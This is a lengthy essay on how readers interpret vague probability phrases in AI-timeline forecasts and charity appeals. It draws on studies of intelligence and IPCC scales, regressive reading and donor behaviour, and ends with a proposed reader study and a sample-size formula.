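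Part of the explanation may be a low base rate rather than a wish to reach a particular answer. Someone who thinks dangerous warming is improbable has a low base rate in mind, and the experiments on snow and medicine show that people give phrases lower numbers when the base rate is low. People may also be answering the easier question of what they themselves think instead of what the scientists meant.

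Readers may also interpret a phrase in the way that suits them. In a study that Budescu and Wallsten describe, 24 French phrases on average seemed to convey higher probabilities when they were about a child passing a test than about a child failing it. That could be another base-rate effect if most children pass. But Cohen and Wallsten found the same pattern in 1992 with spinner lotteries, where participants couldn't draw on everyday experience to judge the odds. For most participants and most phrases, the implied probability was higher for a gain than for a loss.

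This is compatible with the severity effect because the comparisons are different. The lotteries compared good outcomes with bad ones, while Weber and Hilton compared bad outcomes with worse ones. A phrase could convey a higher probability for winning than for losing, and also a higher one for deafness than for insomnia. AGI complicates this because people disagree about whether it would be good or bad. Someone who expects it to cure his illness may read "a serious chance of AGI" hopefully, while someone who expects it to take his job has a reason to hope the writer means a lower probability.

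Vague phrases make it easy for readers to choose a number that suits their preferences. People disagree so widely about what "realistic possibility" means that a reader can do this without misusing the phrase. "Better than even" leaves much less room to do so.

*The polite wiggle-room effect in charity donation decisions*, by Juanchich, Sirota and Bonnefon, reports six experiments in which people adjusted how they saw a request so that they could turn it down without feeling selfish. The experiments were about polite and direct ways of asking, not about probabilities, but a donor who would rather keep his money could find the same kind of excuse in a vague forecast in a charity appeal, by deciding that "a serious chance" doesn't mean very much. A donor who has already given a large sum has the opposite motive, because reading the phrase as a high probability makes his gift look wise.

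### One sentence, two readers

Suppose an organisation writes that "there is a serious chance of catastrophic AI this decade", and two people read it. One has supported AI safety for years and worries about it. The other is a student who is new to the subject and thinks it sounds like science fiction. The table shows which way each influence would probably shift their readings. These directions are inferences from studies of illness, weather, climate and lotteries, since none of the experiments above used a sentence about AI.

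| Influence | Worried supporter | Sceptical newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Up, if recent AI progress makes catastrophe seem less remote | Down, because nothing like it has ever happened |
| Severity | Up, if she thinks that the writer is softening bad news | Unclear |
| Writer's motives | Little change if she trusts the writer, up if she thinks the writer is being cautious | Down, if he expects exaggeration |
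| Prior belief | Up | Probably down |

Most of these influences push the supporter's reading in the same direction, so she will probably take the phrase to mean a higher probability than the average reader does. But the rows overlap, so adding them up as four separate effects would count some influences twice. Her high base rate and her prior belief are largely the same thing, and so is her trust in the writer if she trusts him because he agrees with her. She may also know the field well enough to have heard him give a number, in which case the phrase will hardly matter.

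The newcomer's reading is harder to predict. The severity effect could raise it if catastrophe frightens him, or do nothing if he doesn't take the idea seriously enough to be frightened. The base-rate row in the table depends on him using his own sense of what is normal to work out what the writer means. But he might reason that anyone who writes such sentences is a doomsayer who means 90% by "a serious chance". He would then read the phrase as a higher probability than the supporter does, even though his own belief was close to zero. This would be the opposite of the table's prediction, and the climate findings don't rule it out for AI.

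The adjective "serious" adds to the uncertainty because readers more naturally take it to mean "deserving attention" than "large" when the sentence is about a catastrophe. A reader who takes it that way could estimate the probability at 5% without finding the wording odd.

Suppose a writer uses a verbal probability phrase for the chance of catastrophe this decade, which a supporter reads as 80% and a sceptical newcomer marks down to 25%. If the writer means 5%, the supporter overstates his forecast by 75 points and the newcomer by 20. If he means 50%, the supporter overstates it by 30 points and the newcomer understates it by 25. The newcomer's scepticism can therefore bring him closer to the writer's number or take him further from it, depending on the writer's actual forecast, which the phrase doesn't reveal.

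## Whether fixed scales and added numbers close the gap

An organisation can try to define probability phrases for readers who disagree about what they mean. Sherman Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board of National Estimates, attempted this after the misunderstanding of 1951. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each. Kent recalled that they saw at once that this was a mistake, because intelligence evidence rarely supports such fine distinctions and no reader could have inferred them from the words. They started again from the odds and settled on five bands.

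| Phrase | Kent's figure | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

There are small gaps between the bands, so an analyst who wants to convey 15% has no phrase for it. Our forecaster's 20% for AGI by the end of 2029 falls on the lower edge of "probably not". Kent was also slightly inconsistent about "unlikely". He listed it as a synonym for "probably not", which is 30% on his chart, but told readers in a note that it meant about 25%.

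"Could" has no band, and Kent treated it, like "may" and "might", as a stand-in for "possible", which he reserved for events whose odds the analyst can't estimate. To a reader who knew his rules, "AGI could arrive by 2030" would mean only that arrival by then is neither certain nor impossible. OpenAI's "we believe it could arrive this decade" would puzzle that reader, because Kent accepted "we believe" as a synonym for "probable". He discussed a similar phrase, "we believe it likely", and thought that "we believe" only adds modesty there, while "likely" gives the odds. By that reasoning, OpenAI's sentence gives no odds, because "could" gives none.

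### Kent's quarrel with the "poets"

Some of Kent's colleagues pasted the chart on their office walls, and a few wanted to print it inside the back cover of every estimate. Others laughed at it or never bothered to find out what it was. Kent took the opponents he called "poets" most seriously. They thought writing about human affairs could convey likelihood only in a very general way, and one of them accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision". The poets wanted to keep "may well" and "distinctly possible", which hint at odds where the evidence wouldn't support "probably". Kent called this fudging, and they invited him to write something without it.

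Kent conceded to the poets that many readers are poets too, and that a carefully chosen "probably" is wasted on them. He also couldn't enforce a vocabulary. When the head of American intelligence rewrote a sentence by hand during a meeting, nobody was going to tell him that his wording broke the rules. Kent gave up on an agreed list of phrases and pestered his colleagues instead.

### Three official scales

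Large institutions have since adopted fixed scales of the kind Kent couldn't impose. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the scale for climate reports. American intelligence analysts follow Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). British analysts use the "probability yardstick" in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

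| IPCC | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% | Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, up to 5% |
| Very unlikely, 0–10% | Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% |
| Unlikely, 0–33% | Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% |
| About as likely as not, 33–66% | Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, 66–100% | Likely, 55–80% | Likely, 55–75% |
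| Very likely, 90–100% | Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% |
| Virtually certain, 99–100% | Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95% to under 100% |

The IPCC's bands overlap, since "likely" extends to 100% and therefore includes "very likely". The American bands meet at their edges. The British bands have gaps of about five points between them. These gaps hardly matter if analysts round to the nearest 5%, except that 50% falls into one, so a British analyst has no approved phrase for an event that seems exactly as likely as not.

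The scales also define the same word differently. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" on the British and American scales but not on the IPCC's, so the forecaster would have to word her timeline differently depending on the institution.

| AGI by the end of | Her number | IPCC | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely |
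| 2030 | 28% | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 2032 | 39% | About as likely as not | Unlikely | Realistic possibility |
| 2035 | 50% | About as likely as not | Roughly even chance | No phrase |

None of the three scales defines "plausible", "could" or "a serious chance", so a donor who looked up the wording of a typical AI appeal would not find it there. The British guidance warns analysts against writing that something "might happen", because the phrase implies a judgement without making clear what it is.

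The official phrase closest to "a serious chance" is probably "realistic possibility", which is a poor model. The British guidance says its terms match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible, but this one did badly in Kucharski's quiz. Its official meaning has also changed. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues reproduced a British scale that put the phrase at 25–50%. They were startled to find that the British and American scales of the time differed on every phrase.

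Writers who have a fixed scale don't always keep to it. Dhami (2018) found that intelligence analysts used a wide variety of wording, left out some of the phrases on the official lists, and may have used others in their own way. The UK Government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* allow for this by telling analysts to state and explain any probability wording from outside the yardstick. In climate science, *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, notes criticism that the Fifth Assessment Report applied the IPCC's framework inconsistently.

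### What readers do with the definitions

The largest test of a fixed scale used the IPCC's. Budescu and three colleagues published the study in 2014, and Budescu (2016) summarises it in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. They collected almost 11,000 valid responses in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports, such as one saying that heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent, and estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey. One group had access to the IPCC's official table of phrases and probability ranges. The other saw the dual format, which gives the range beside the phrase every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

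About 27% of best estimates fell inside the official range with the table, and about 40% did with the dual format. The improvement appeared in every sample and was greatest for the extreme phrases, where agreement rose from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely". The dual format also made readings more alike across languages.

Even so, most people who had just read "greater than 90%" still answered 90% or less. Some may have let their own views on climate change influence their answers, and the notation may have confused others. Harris and colleagues later reported that people read "likely" and "unlikely" as further from 50% when the range gives both ends ("66–100%") than when it gives only one ("> 66%").

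A study of American intelligence phrases produced much better results. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers*, gave 924 people eight sentences from intelligence reports in one of four formats. A control group saw only the words. A second group could click a link to the official table, a third could hover over the phrase to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets.

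Participants gave the lowest and highest probabilities that the report's authors could have meant, as well as a best estimate. The researchers then calculated how far each person's range overlapped with the official one:

overlap = shared part of the two ranges ÷ total span of both.

If someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 points out of a combined span of 19, so the overlap is 53%. The average overlap was 32% for words alone, 39% for the clickable table, 40% for the hovering text and 66% for brackets. This measure is strict, in that a person who reads "likely" as 60–70% scores only 40%, even though that range is entirely within the official 55–80%.

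The table and the hovering text failed mainly because people didn't use them. Only about half of each group ever did, although the instructions had mentioned the feature. In the table group, even those who clicked did so for only about two of the eight sentences. A charity that defines "a serious chance" on a linked page can expect most of its readers not to read the definition.

Best estimates are easier to compare across studies, so the table below gives the share of them that fell inside the official range. The first row shows results from an earlier survey by Budescu and two colleagues, which also used the IPCC's terms.

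| Study | Words alone | Table available | Range beside the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC terms, 2012 | 21% | 19% | 30% |
| IPCC terms, 24 countries, 2014 | – | 27% | 40% |
| US intelligence terms, 2019 | 59% | 64% | 82% |

In all three studies, a separate table does little and a range beside the phrase helps. The figures in the last row are much higher, probably in large part because the American scale is closer to how people already use the words. For example, reading "likely" as 60% and "very likely" as 85% fits the American definitions but not the IPCC's. The American bands also don't overlap, unlike the IPCC's. The participants differed too. Wintle and colleagues recruited people who had already signed up to hear about a research project, and those with better number skills agreed more closely with the scale. Finally, few readers have firm prior beliefs about the sort of events that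 intelligence reports discuss, whereas many have them about climate change. AI risk is probably more like climate change here, so a charity that prints ranges beside its phrases should plan for the figures in the middle row, though it may get the higher ones in the last row.

### A scale built from readers' own usage

If people resist official definitions, a committee could start from what they already take the phrases to mean. Ho and colleagues did this with the American participants in the 24-country study, who had also said what the four phrases meant to them outside any sentence. In one method, the researchers plotted the best estimates for neighbouring phrases and put the boundary where the two curves crossed. In the other, they used each person's lowest, best and highest figures to calculate how well each probability fitted each phrase, then assigned it to the phrase it fitted best.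 The second method produced the wider band for "likely".

| Phrase | IPCC | From best estimates | From full ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | above 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

When tested on the British and Australian participants, the new bands contained between 41% and 50% of best estimates, depending on the country and the method, compared with 25–27% for the IPCC's bands.

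This result is weaker than it looks. The new "very likely" is up to three and a half times as wide as the old one, so it would include more answers even if readers understood the phrase no better. Participants had also seen the IPCC's table, not the new scale, so the test doesn't show how they would have responded after reading the new one. And both methods allow a writer to call an event "likely" when she thinks it has a 45% chance. A donor who learned that a charity's "likely" included events it expected not to happen would feel cheated, even though that usage may match how people answer surveys. Budescu's example of a revised band, a "likely" of 60–85%, avoids this problem. Budescu also proposed that authors print a narrower range whenever their evidence allowed it.

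### Whether the words add anything

None of these experiments included a group that saw only numbers, so they couldn't show whether the phrase helped. A 2021 experiment included one. About 1,200 people in Canada and the United States read a NATO scale that defines "unlikely" as 10–40% and "likely" as 60–90%, then read a fictional analyst's forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. Some saw the word, some saw the word with its range, and some saw only the range.

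People who saw the range alone understood the analyst as well as people who saw the range and the word. Those who saw only the word did much worse, although they had read its definition moments earlier and could look at it again before answering. Their median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were almost the same, at about 50%.

Some evidence suggests that adding a phrase to a number can make readers' estimates less accurate. In 2016, Knapp, Gardner and Woolf told people about the side effects of a cancer treatment, either with a phrase and a number, such as "common" and "up to 1 in 10", or with the number alone. Both groups tended to overestimate the risk, but the group that saw the phrase overestimated it far more. "Common" suggests something more frequent than one in ten, and adding the number didn't correct that impression. If a fundraiser writes "a serious chance (20%)", readers could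 easily overestimate the probability in the same way.

Printing an official range beside a phrase can also mislead readers. Suppose the forecaster follows the American scale and writes "AGI by 2030 is unlikely (20–45%)". The range is her institution's definition of "unlikely", but a reader will naturally take it as a measure of her own uncertainty, and might even conclude that she considers 45% a reasonable estimate. Giving her own range without the word would remove this confusion.

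Adding numbers in brackets is a large improvement on words alone, but the benefit seems to come from the numbers. Phrases still have uses that these experiments didn't measure. They are easier to say aloud, and their direction can keep readers' attention on an event, as "a small possibility" did in the climate experiments.

### The pull towards 50%

Budescu reports that the public in every country took the IPCC's phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the authors intended. This is regressive reading. A simple formula for it is

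R = 50% + k(W − 50%),

where W is the probability the author intends, R is the one the reader takes, and k is a number between 0 and 1. If k is 1, the reader understands the author perfectly. If it is 0, every phrase means 50% to him.

In the 2012 survey, participants on average took "unlikely" to mean 44% and "likely" to mean 54%. If the authors meant the midpoints of the official ranges, 16.5% and 83%, then k was 0.18 for the first phrase and 0.12 for the second. The table shows what would happen if readers treated AI forecasts the same way, with k at 0.15.

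| Writer means | Reader takes | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | +34 points |
| 30% | 47% | +17 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 53% | −17 points |
| 90% | 56% | −34 points |

Readers take phrases for high probabilities to mean something lower than the writer intended, and phrases for low probabilities to mean something higher. A charity that calls AGI "very unlikely" by 2028 would make it sound closer than the charity believes, and one that calls AGI "very likely" by 2050 would make it sound further away. This regressive reading makes AGI seem more imminent than a forecaster with long timelines intends, but less imminent than intended by someone who is nearly sure it will come this decade.

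These are probably worst-case figures, since the pull was much weaker among participants in Wintle and colleagues' study. They interpreted the most extreme phrases as closer to the middle of the scale, but took "unlikely" to mean 29% on average in a sentence and 22% alone, both below the American band's midpoint of 32.5%. If the forecaster called AGI by 2030 "unlikely", meaning her 28%, readers like these would be within about six points of her forecast, while readers like those in the 2012 survey would overstate it by 16 points.

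Some of the pull towards the middle may not reflect how anyone understands the words. A reader can undershoot 5% by at most 5 points but can overshoot it by 95, so careless answers alone will raise the average. Other people may answer "50%" when they mean "I don't know". In the 2021 experiment, about one in ten participants who saw only a word gave 50% as their lowest, best and highest estimate, as if they couldn't turn the word into a number. When the researchers left out everyone who answered about 50%, the medians for "likely" and "unlikely" moved into NATO's official ranges. The formula may therefore describe a mixture of people who understand a phrase fairly well and people who attach no number to it, with hardly anyone at the average.

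### A common scale for AI safety

In 2024, an AI safety researcher proposed that the field adopt the IPCC's terms, especially in position papers and in writing for the public. The researcher argued that most people who disagree with AI safety researchers are honestly confused about the researchers' claims, as many people once were about climate science, and that clear terms would help them. The IPCC's terms were the obvious choice because climate science, another controversial field, had been using them for about thirty years.

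The proposal's author acknowledged that AI researchers sometimes discuss probabilities more extreme than the IPCC's scale can express, since "virtually certain" doesn't distinguish 99% from 99.99%. The author thought writers should probably use numbers for such cases anyway. One commenter pointed to the British yardstick, whose bands don't overlap. The author preferred overlapping bands for discussing risk, arguing that a researcher more often wants to say "at least 66%" than "between 56% and 70%", and would give an approximate figure if she had a narrow range in mind. Another commenter suggested putting the probability in brackets after the phrase instead of in a table elsewhere. The author agreed that this would often be better, and thought plain numbers were best more than half the time.

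The experiments support the commenter who wanted brackets. They give less support to the claim that the IPCC's terms have been shown to work, because fewer than one in three readers interpreted them correctly when the definitions were in a separate table. *Confident, likely, or both* notes that the IPCC's framework had not changed since 2010, despite the criticism.

The scale would also be awkward for the messages that AI organisations most want to send. The forecaster's 20% by the end of 2029 would have to be called "unlikely", which has the dismissive tone that worried Kent. Fundraisers would probably go back to "plausible", which the scale doesn't include.

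A common scale might help writers more than readers. The UK Government says that its yardstick makes analysts reach a clear judgement, because they can't choose a phrase without deciding which band their estimate falls in. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each member of a team write down an estimate before the group discusses it, since groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident. If Kent's Board had done this in 1951, its members would have discovered their disagreement before they published the estimate. Staff at an AI charity could write down their own estimates in five minutes, whatever wording they then chose.

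### What a number costs the writer

Studies have repeatedly found that people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers. Writers have some good reasons to prefer words. The UK Government uses them because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more exact than it is. This objection fully applies to AGI, which has no track record from which to calculate a probability. Our forecaster's 28% for 2030 looks like the output of a model, and she would have trouble explaining why it isn't 25% or 31%.

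A forecaster who worries that a number will look too exact can round it. "About 30%" is less exact than "28%", and "20 to 40%" is less exact again, but both are far more informative than "plausible". A Canadian intelligence unit tried something similar between 2004 and 2011, when it printed a score out of ten beside its phrases, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues cite a report by Barnes, who promoted the system, that analysts resisted at first because they thought numbers would look like scientific measurements. They got used to it, and Barnes believed that the numbers made people pay more attention to the judgements. Barnes ran the trial and so was not a neutral judge, but the unit's use of the scores for eight years suggests that they were useful.

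Writers may also have a less respectable reason to be vague, since vague forecasts are hard to prove wrong. ODNI tells American analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of error, and to state the likelihood, timing and nature of an event clearly enough for others to check their accuracy. "AGI could plausibly arrive within a few years" is too vague about all three to meet that standard.

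Suppose 2030 begins without AGI. A charity that had written "a serious chance this decade" could say that it never called AGI probable, but donors who had taken the phrase to mean 60% or 70% would reasonably feel misled. If it had written "20%", it could answer that it had always thought AGI would probably not arrive by then. Some donors would ignore the number and still count this as a miss. Toby Ord has remarked that people treat a named year as a deadline, which suggests that there could be many such donors.

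Numbers make it possible to score forecasts more fairly. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2029, a forecast of 20% scores 0.04 and one of 60% scores 0.36. If it does arrive, they score 0.64 and 0.16. One event is weak evidence of anyone's judgement, because a good forecaster's 20% events should still happen a fifth of the time. A charity that wanted donors to trust its view of AGI could publish numerical forecasts of smaller developments each year and report how they scored, which it couldn't do for developments it had only called "plausible".

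Adding a number doesn't fix a badly described event, though. A survey might ask experts what share of a panel will say in 2031 that AGI has arrived, and get an average answer of 25%. A newsletter could report this as "experts see a 25% chance of AGI by 2031". But the experts were predicting their colleagues' opinions. They could all be sure that AGI won't have arrived by then and that a quarter of the panel will say it has. Readers would understand the percentage but be wrong about what the experts believe, and they would see less reason to check because the figure looks exact.

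### Rewriting an appeal

Suppose the forecaster's employer sends her the draft of a letter to donors: "There is a serious chance that AGI could arrive this decade, and we need your help to prepare." Her own numbers are 20% by the end of 2029 and 50% by the end of 2035. She could send back this version:

"We think there is about a 20% chance that AI will match people across most intellectual work by the end of 2029, and about a 50% chance by the end of 2035. Some well-informed forecasters expect it decades later. We need your help to prepare."

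She has removed "serious" because it might make readers interpret the number beside it as higher, and "could" because it adds nothing to the number. She keeps "chance" because it focuses the reader on the event and "a 20% chance" is ordinary English. She replaces "AGI" with a description so that readers are less likely to confuse it with superintelligence, and gives an exact date to make clear when the decade ends. The second date shows a donor that she also sees a chance of AGI arriving after 2029. She mentions other forecasters because a percentage can make a forecast look like the consensus of a field.

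Her colleagues will complain that the new version is twice as long and less stirring. If they insist on a single date, she should choose it based on what the money would fund. She should use the 20% date for a project that must finish by 2029 and the 50% date for a ten-year research programme.

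## What is known about donors and students

There appears to be no published study in which AI safety donors, fellows or students put numbers on a phrase about when AGI will arrive. The forecaster's colleagues could settle their argument over the letter by sending each version to half of a mailing list and asking recipients what probability it conveyed.

*Would UK respondents like "effective giving" or "AI safety" more?* describes the most closely related message test from inside the field, a pilot study in which about 1,200 people rated how much they liked areas such as "AI safety" and "global catastrophic risk reduction". The results might help a charity decide what to call its work, but they don't show what odds people attach to "plausible".

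Some trials registered with the American Economic Association involve students or career choices. In *Adapting to AI*, researchers plan to tell undergraduates how generative AI has changed various occupations and then follow their choice of major. Cullen (2026) describes a similar trial with an online survey in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice*. Both trials vary what people learn about jobs, not how likely a forecast sounds. The design of *Anticipating AI*, a trial on beliefs about technological progress, is hidden so that participants can't discover it. The intervention was due to end in September 2026. This trial may include a relevant comparison, so unpublished work could already have filled part of the gap.

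### An experiment that changed the date

The closest study is a March 2024 survey of 2,440 American adults by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, about "transformative AI" that would threaten jobs. They randomly assigned participants to read that it would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to a control group that read no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reprints the abstract of their article, and UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) paraphrases the vignettes. In each vignette, experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses.

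Participants then estimated when their own jobs and other people's would be automated. They also rated their confidence in these estimates, their worry about job loss, and their support for policies such as retraining and a universal basic income.

Taken together, the people who read a date were modestly more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group. They also predicted automation somewhat sooner, but the shift was small and their policy views hardly changed. Which date they read made little difference. People who read 2026 were not significantly more alarmed than people who read 2060.

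UC Merced reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about their jobs, but that only the 2060 version raised this worry significantly. Both can be true if the increases for the nearer dates were too small to rule out chance. According to the abstract, which is the safer guide, shorter timelines generally did not increase concern.

The researchers suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than an imminent date, though they didn't test how credible people found the experts. If they are right, readers may believe a charity less when it names a very early date. The early dates may also have been no news to participants. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that the median American adult surveyed in 2023 expected AGI within two years. Someone who already expects it in 2025 has little reason to worry more after reading 2026. The surveys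 asked about different events, so this is only a guess.

Opinions may also have changed since March 2024. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that American workers, on average, put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%.

The main limitation for probability phrases is that Menon and Zhang varied only the date. According to UC Merced's description, each vignette gave a year but no odds of arrival, so the experiment can't show whether "a serious chance by 2030" alarms people more than "plausible by 2030".

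### Understanding a forecast without believing it

Menon and Zhang asked participants for their own expectations, not what they thought the experts meant. A participant could understand the 2026 forecast and still answer 2045. Overstated imminence concerns only what readers think the writer believes, so an experiment that measures readers' own beliefs can miss it.

Suppose a reader averages his earlier belief with what he takes from the message:

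B = (1 − a)·P + a·R,

where B is his belief after reading, P is his belief before, R is the reader's number and a is the weight he gives to the writer. The table shows what happens if he starts at 5% and reads one of two phrases, which he takes to mean 40% and 60%.

| Weight he gives to the writer | Belief after the 40% phrase | Belief after the 60% phrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.5% | 10.5% | 2 points |
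| 50% | 22.5% | 32.5% | 10 points |

A 2-point difference in beliefs would be hard to detect in a survey of sceptical strangers, even though they read the phrases as 20 points apart. Subscribers to an AI safety newsletter presumably trust it more than strangers do, so a misleading phrase would change their beliefs more. Menon and Zhang's result is therefore some reassurance that one alarming message won't greatly change the public's expectations, but it is less reassuring about donors who already trust the writer.

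*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI professionals, who rated their agreement with various statements before and after a short reading, and separately rated whether they had found its arguments "plausible and convincing". The readings didn't change their beliefs significantly. All participants had a master's-level understanding of machine learning or at least a year of relevant work, so they resemble the people safety organisations hope to recruit. The survey included no question about what probability a writer had in mind.

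Experiments on AI and jobs have also measured how likely people think an outcome is. In *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran seven experiments comparing a forecast that AI will replace 77% of human jobs, including service, manufacturing and agriculture, with the same forecast plus a figure for each sector (24%, 26% and 27%). People who saw the sector figures judged mass unemployment from AI less likely and felt less threatened by AI, even when the total losses in their version were larger.

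Wu and colleagues think that readers treat a list of sectors as accumulating evidence, but average the percentages when these are given. If readers also average probabilities across years, the forecaster should be careful about printing hers year by year. Her figures for 2027 to 2030 are 4%, 6%, 10% and 8%, which add up to 28% but average 7%. She can avoid the problem by printing the cumulative figure. No one has tested this with dates, and the original comparison involved shares of jobs, not the probability of an event.

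### What carries over to students

Many experiments on verbal probabilities used students, including the Norwegians who put "possible" near 50% and the Bostonians who judged hurricanes and snow flurries. The general findings should therefore apply to students at least as well as to anyone else. But students who apply for AI safety fellowships are unusual, because they have probably read a good deal about AGI and may already have a date in mind for its arrival.

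Kucharski's quiz allows a rough comparison by age and education. He found small differences by age and country and some trend with education, though he gives no figure for the education trend. His statistical model compares how high people's answers are, not how widely they vary, so it doesn't show whether educated readers agree with one another more.

Thimons counts 141 participants aged 18 to 24, enough to estimate their average for "could happen" to within about 3 points, assuming their answers vary as much as everyone else's (a standard deviation of 18.2 points). If young adults read the phrase 10 points higher than older people, the data would show it. Kucharski has published all the answers, so anyone could compare age groups phrase by phrase, and compare the spread of answers within each level of education.

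Kucharski's quiz-takers, who were educated volunteers, gave "likely" an average of 72.6%. Britons surveyed for YouGov's *How likely is likely?* gave it an average of 6.65 out of 10. The public may therefore take the word to mean a slightly lower probability than the volunteers do, though the different scales could also explain a gap of this size.

### Whether forecasting experience helps

In Wark's survey from the 1960s, the analysts, who wrote intelligence estimates, agreed with one another about probability phrases no more than the policy officers, who mostly read the estimates but were not novices. Across the seven phrases in the earlier table that both groups rated, an average of 71% of analysts and 72% of policy officers came within 10 points of their group's most common answer.

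Professional weather forecasters used a fixed meaning for "chance" at work, but not when they read about ankles and flu shots. Skill with numbers helped in the 2019 experiment on intelligence phrases, but people in that experiment could see official definitions. Experience may make it easier to learn a scale without making people agree on what phrases mean when they have no scale. A direct comparison of superforecasters and beginners reading the same undefined phrases would be stronger evidence, but there doesn't seem to be one.

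A foundation that hires an experienced forecaster to read AI appeals shouldn't rely on her to know what a writer means by "a serious chance". Her experience is more useful if it prompts her to ask the writer for a number.

### What carries over to donors

There is less evidence on donors. Researchers have studied giving to charities that guard against events that may never happen, and have asked whether donors' attitudes to risk, empathy or skill with numbers predict their choices. These questions concern how donors act on uncertainty rather than how they interpret probability phrases.

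The size of a gift is a poor measure of how a donor read a probability phrase, because he also weighs other uncertainties. Suppose he thinks that a grant is useful only if AGI arrives this decade, and that it then has a 5% chance of making a difference. If he takes "a serious chance" to mean 60% when the writer meant 20%, he sees a 3% chance that his money matters instead of a 1% chance. The misreading triples the grant's apparent value, but doubts about the charity could easily cancel that out.

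### The missing study

A useful study would show real sentences to donors, students and members of the public, and ask the people who wrote them what they meant. OpenAI's "could arrive this decade" and 80,000 Hours' "plausible" by 2030 are obvious candidates. Each participant would first read a single sentence, as newsletter readers do, and answer these questions:

1. What probability does the writer have in mind that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030?
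2. What are the lowest and highest probabilities the writer could mean?
3. By what year does the writer think AGI is 50% likely to have arrived, if ever?
4. What probability would you give yourself for AGI by the end of 2030?

The last question separates belief from understanding. Half of the participants should answer it before they read the sentence, so researchers can see whether stating an opinion first affects how people interpret the writer.

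The order of the date and probability questions should vary too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave some AI researchers fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave others fixed probabilities and asked for years. The public can answer questions in the first format. In a pilot study in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, Americans' median probabilities rose sensibly with the date, from 44% by 2027 to 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) includes a short introduction that researchers could borrow. It explains, for instance, that 50% means an event is as likely to happen as not.

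Writers and readers must answer in the same format. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, cites an earlier survey in which a change of wording shifted people's estimates of the risk of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. If writers gave odds and readers moved a slider, some of the apparent overstatement could come from the difference in format.

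The definition of AGI is harder to handle. Writers need a precise one, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's, which also requires AI to cost at most five times as much as human labour. But newsletter readers usually get no definition, and giving them one would remove a mistake that the study should measure. In the Sentience Institute's survey, which defined neither term, the median date for "human-level" AI was three years later than the one for AGI. The public seems to think AGI is easier to reach than many writers do. Researchers could give the definition to half of the readers and measure how much their answers differ from the other half's.

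Everyone who approved a sentence should independently write down the probability they meant it to convey, before seeing any readers' answers. They may disagree as widely as Kent's colleagues did, so the researchers should report the spread of the writers' numbers along with the typical overstatement.

At least one test sentence should be based on a known number. For example, 80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave AGI an average 25% chance of arriving by 2029. Half of the readers could see that figure, and the other half could read that AGI "could arrive by 2029" according to the same forecasters. If the first group's estimates averaged 25% and the second group's averaged 40%, the wording would have added 15 percentage points.

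Chatbots are poor substitutes for donors, though asking them would be quicker. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compares how language models turn probability phrases into numbers. When the researchers asked for explanations, each model's answers became more consistent but differed more from those of other models. The paper also tests models by having them convert between words and numbers in both directions, which is worth trying on people. A charity could ask one employee to put 20% into words, then show those words to a colleague and ask for a number.

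### How many readers it needs

To compare two wordings, researchers need enough people for a real difference to stand out from ordinary disagreement. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of people's answers and δ is the difference the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the wordings are really equivalent. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power.

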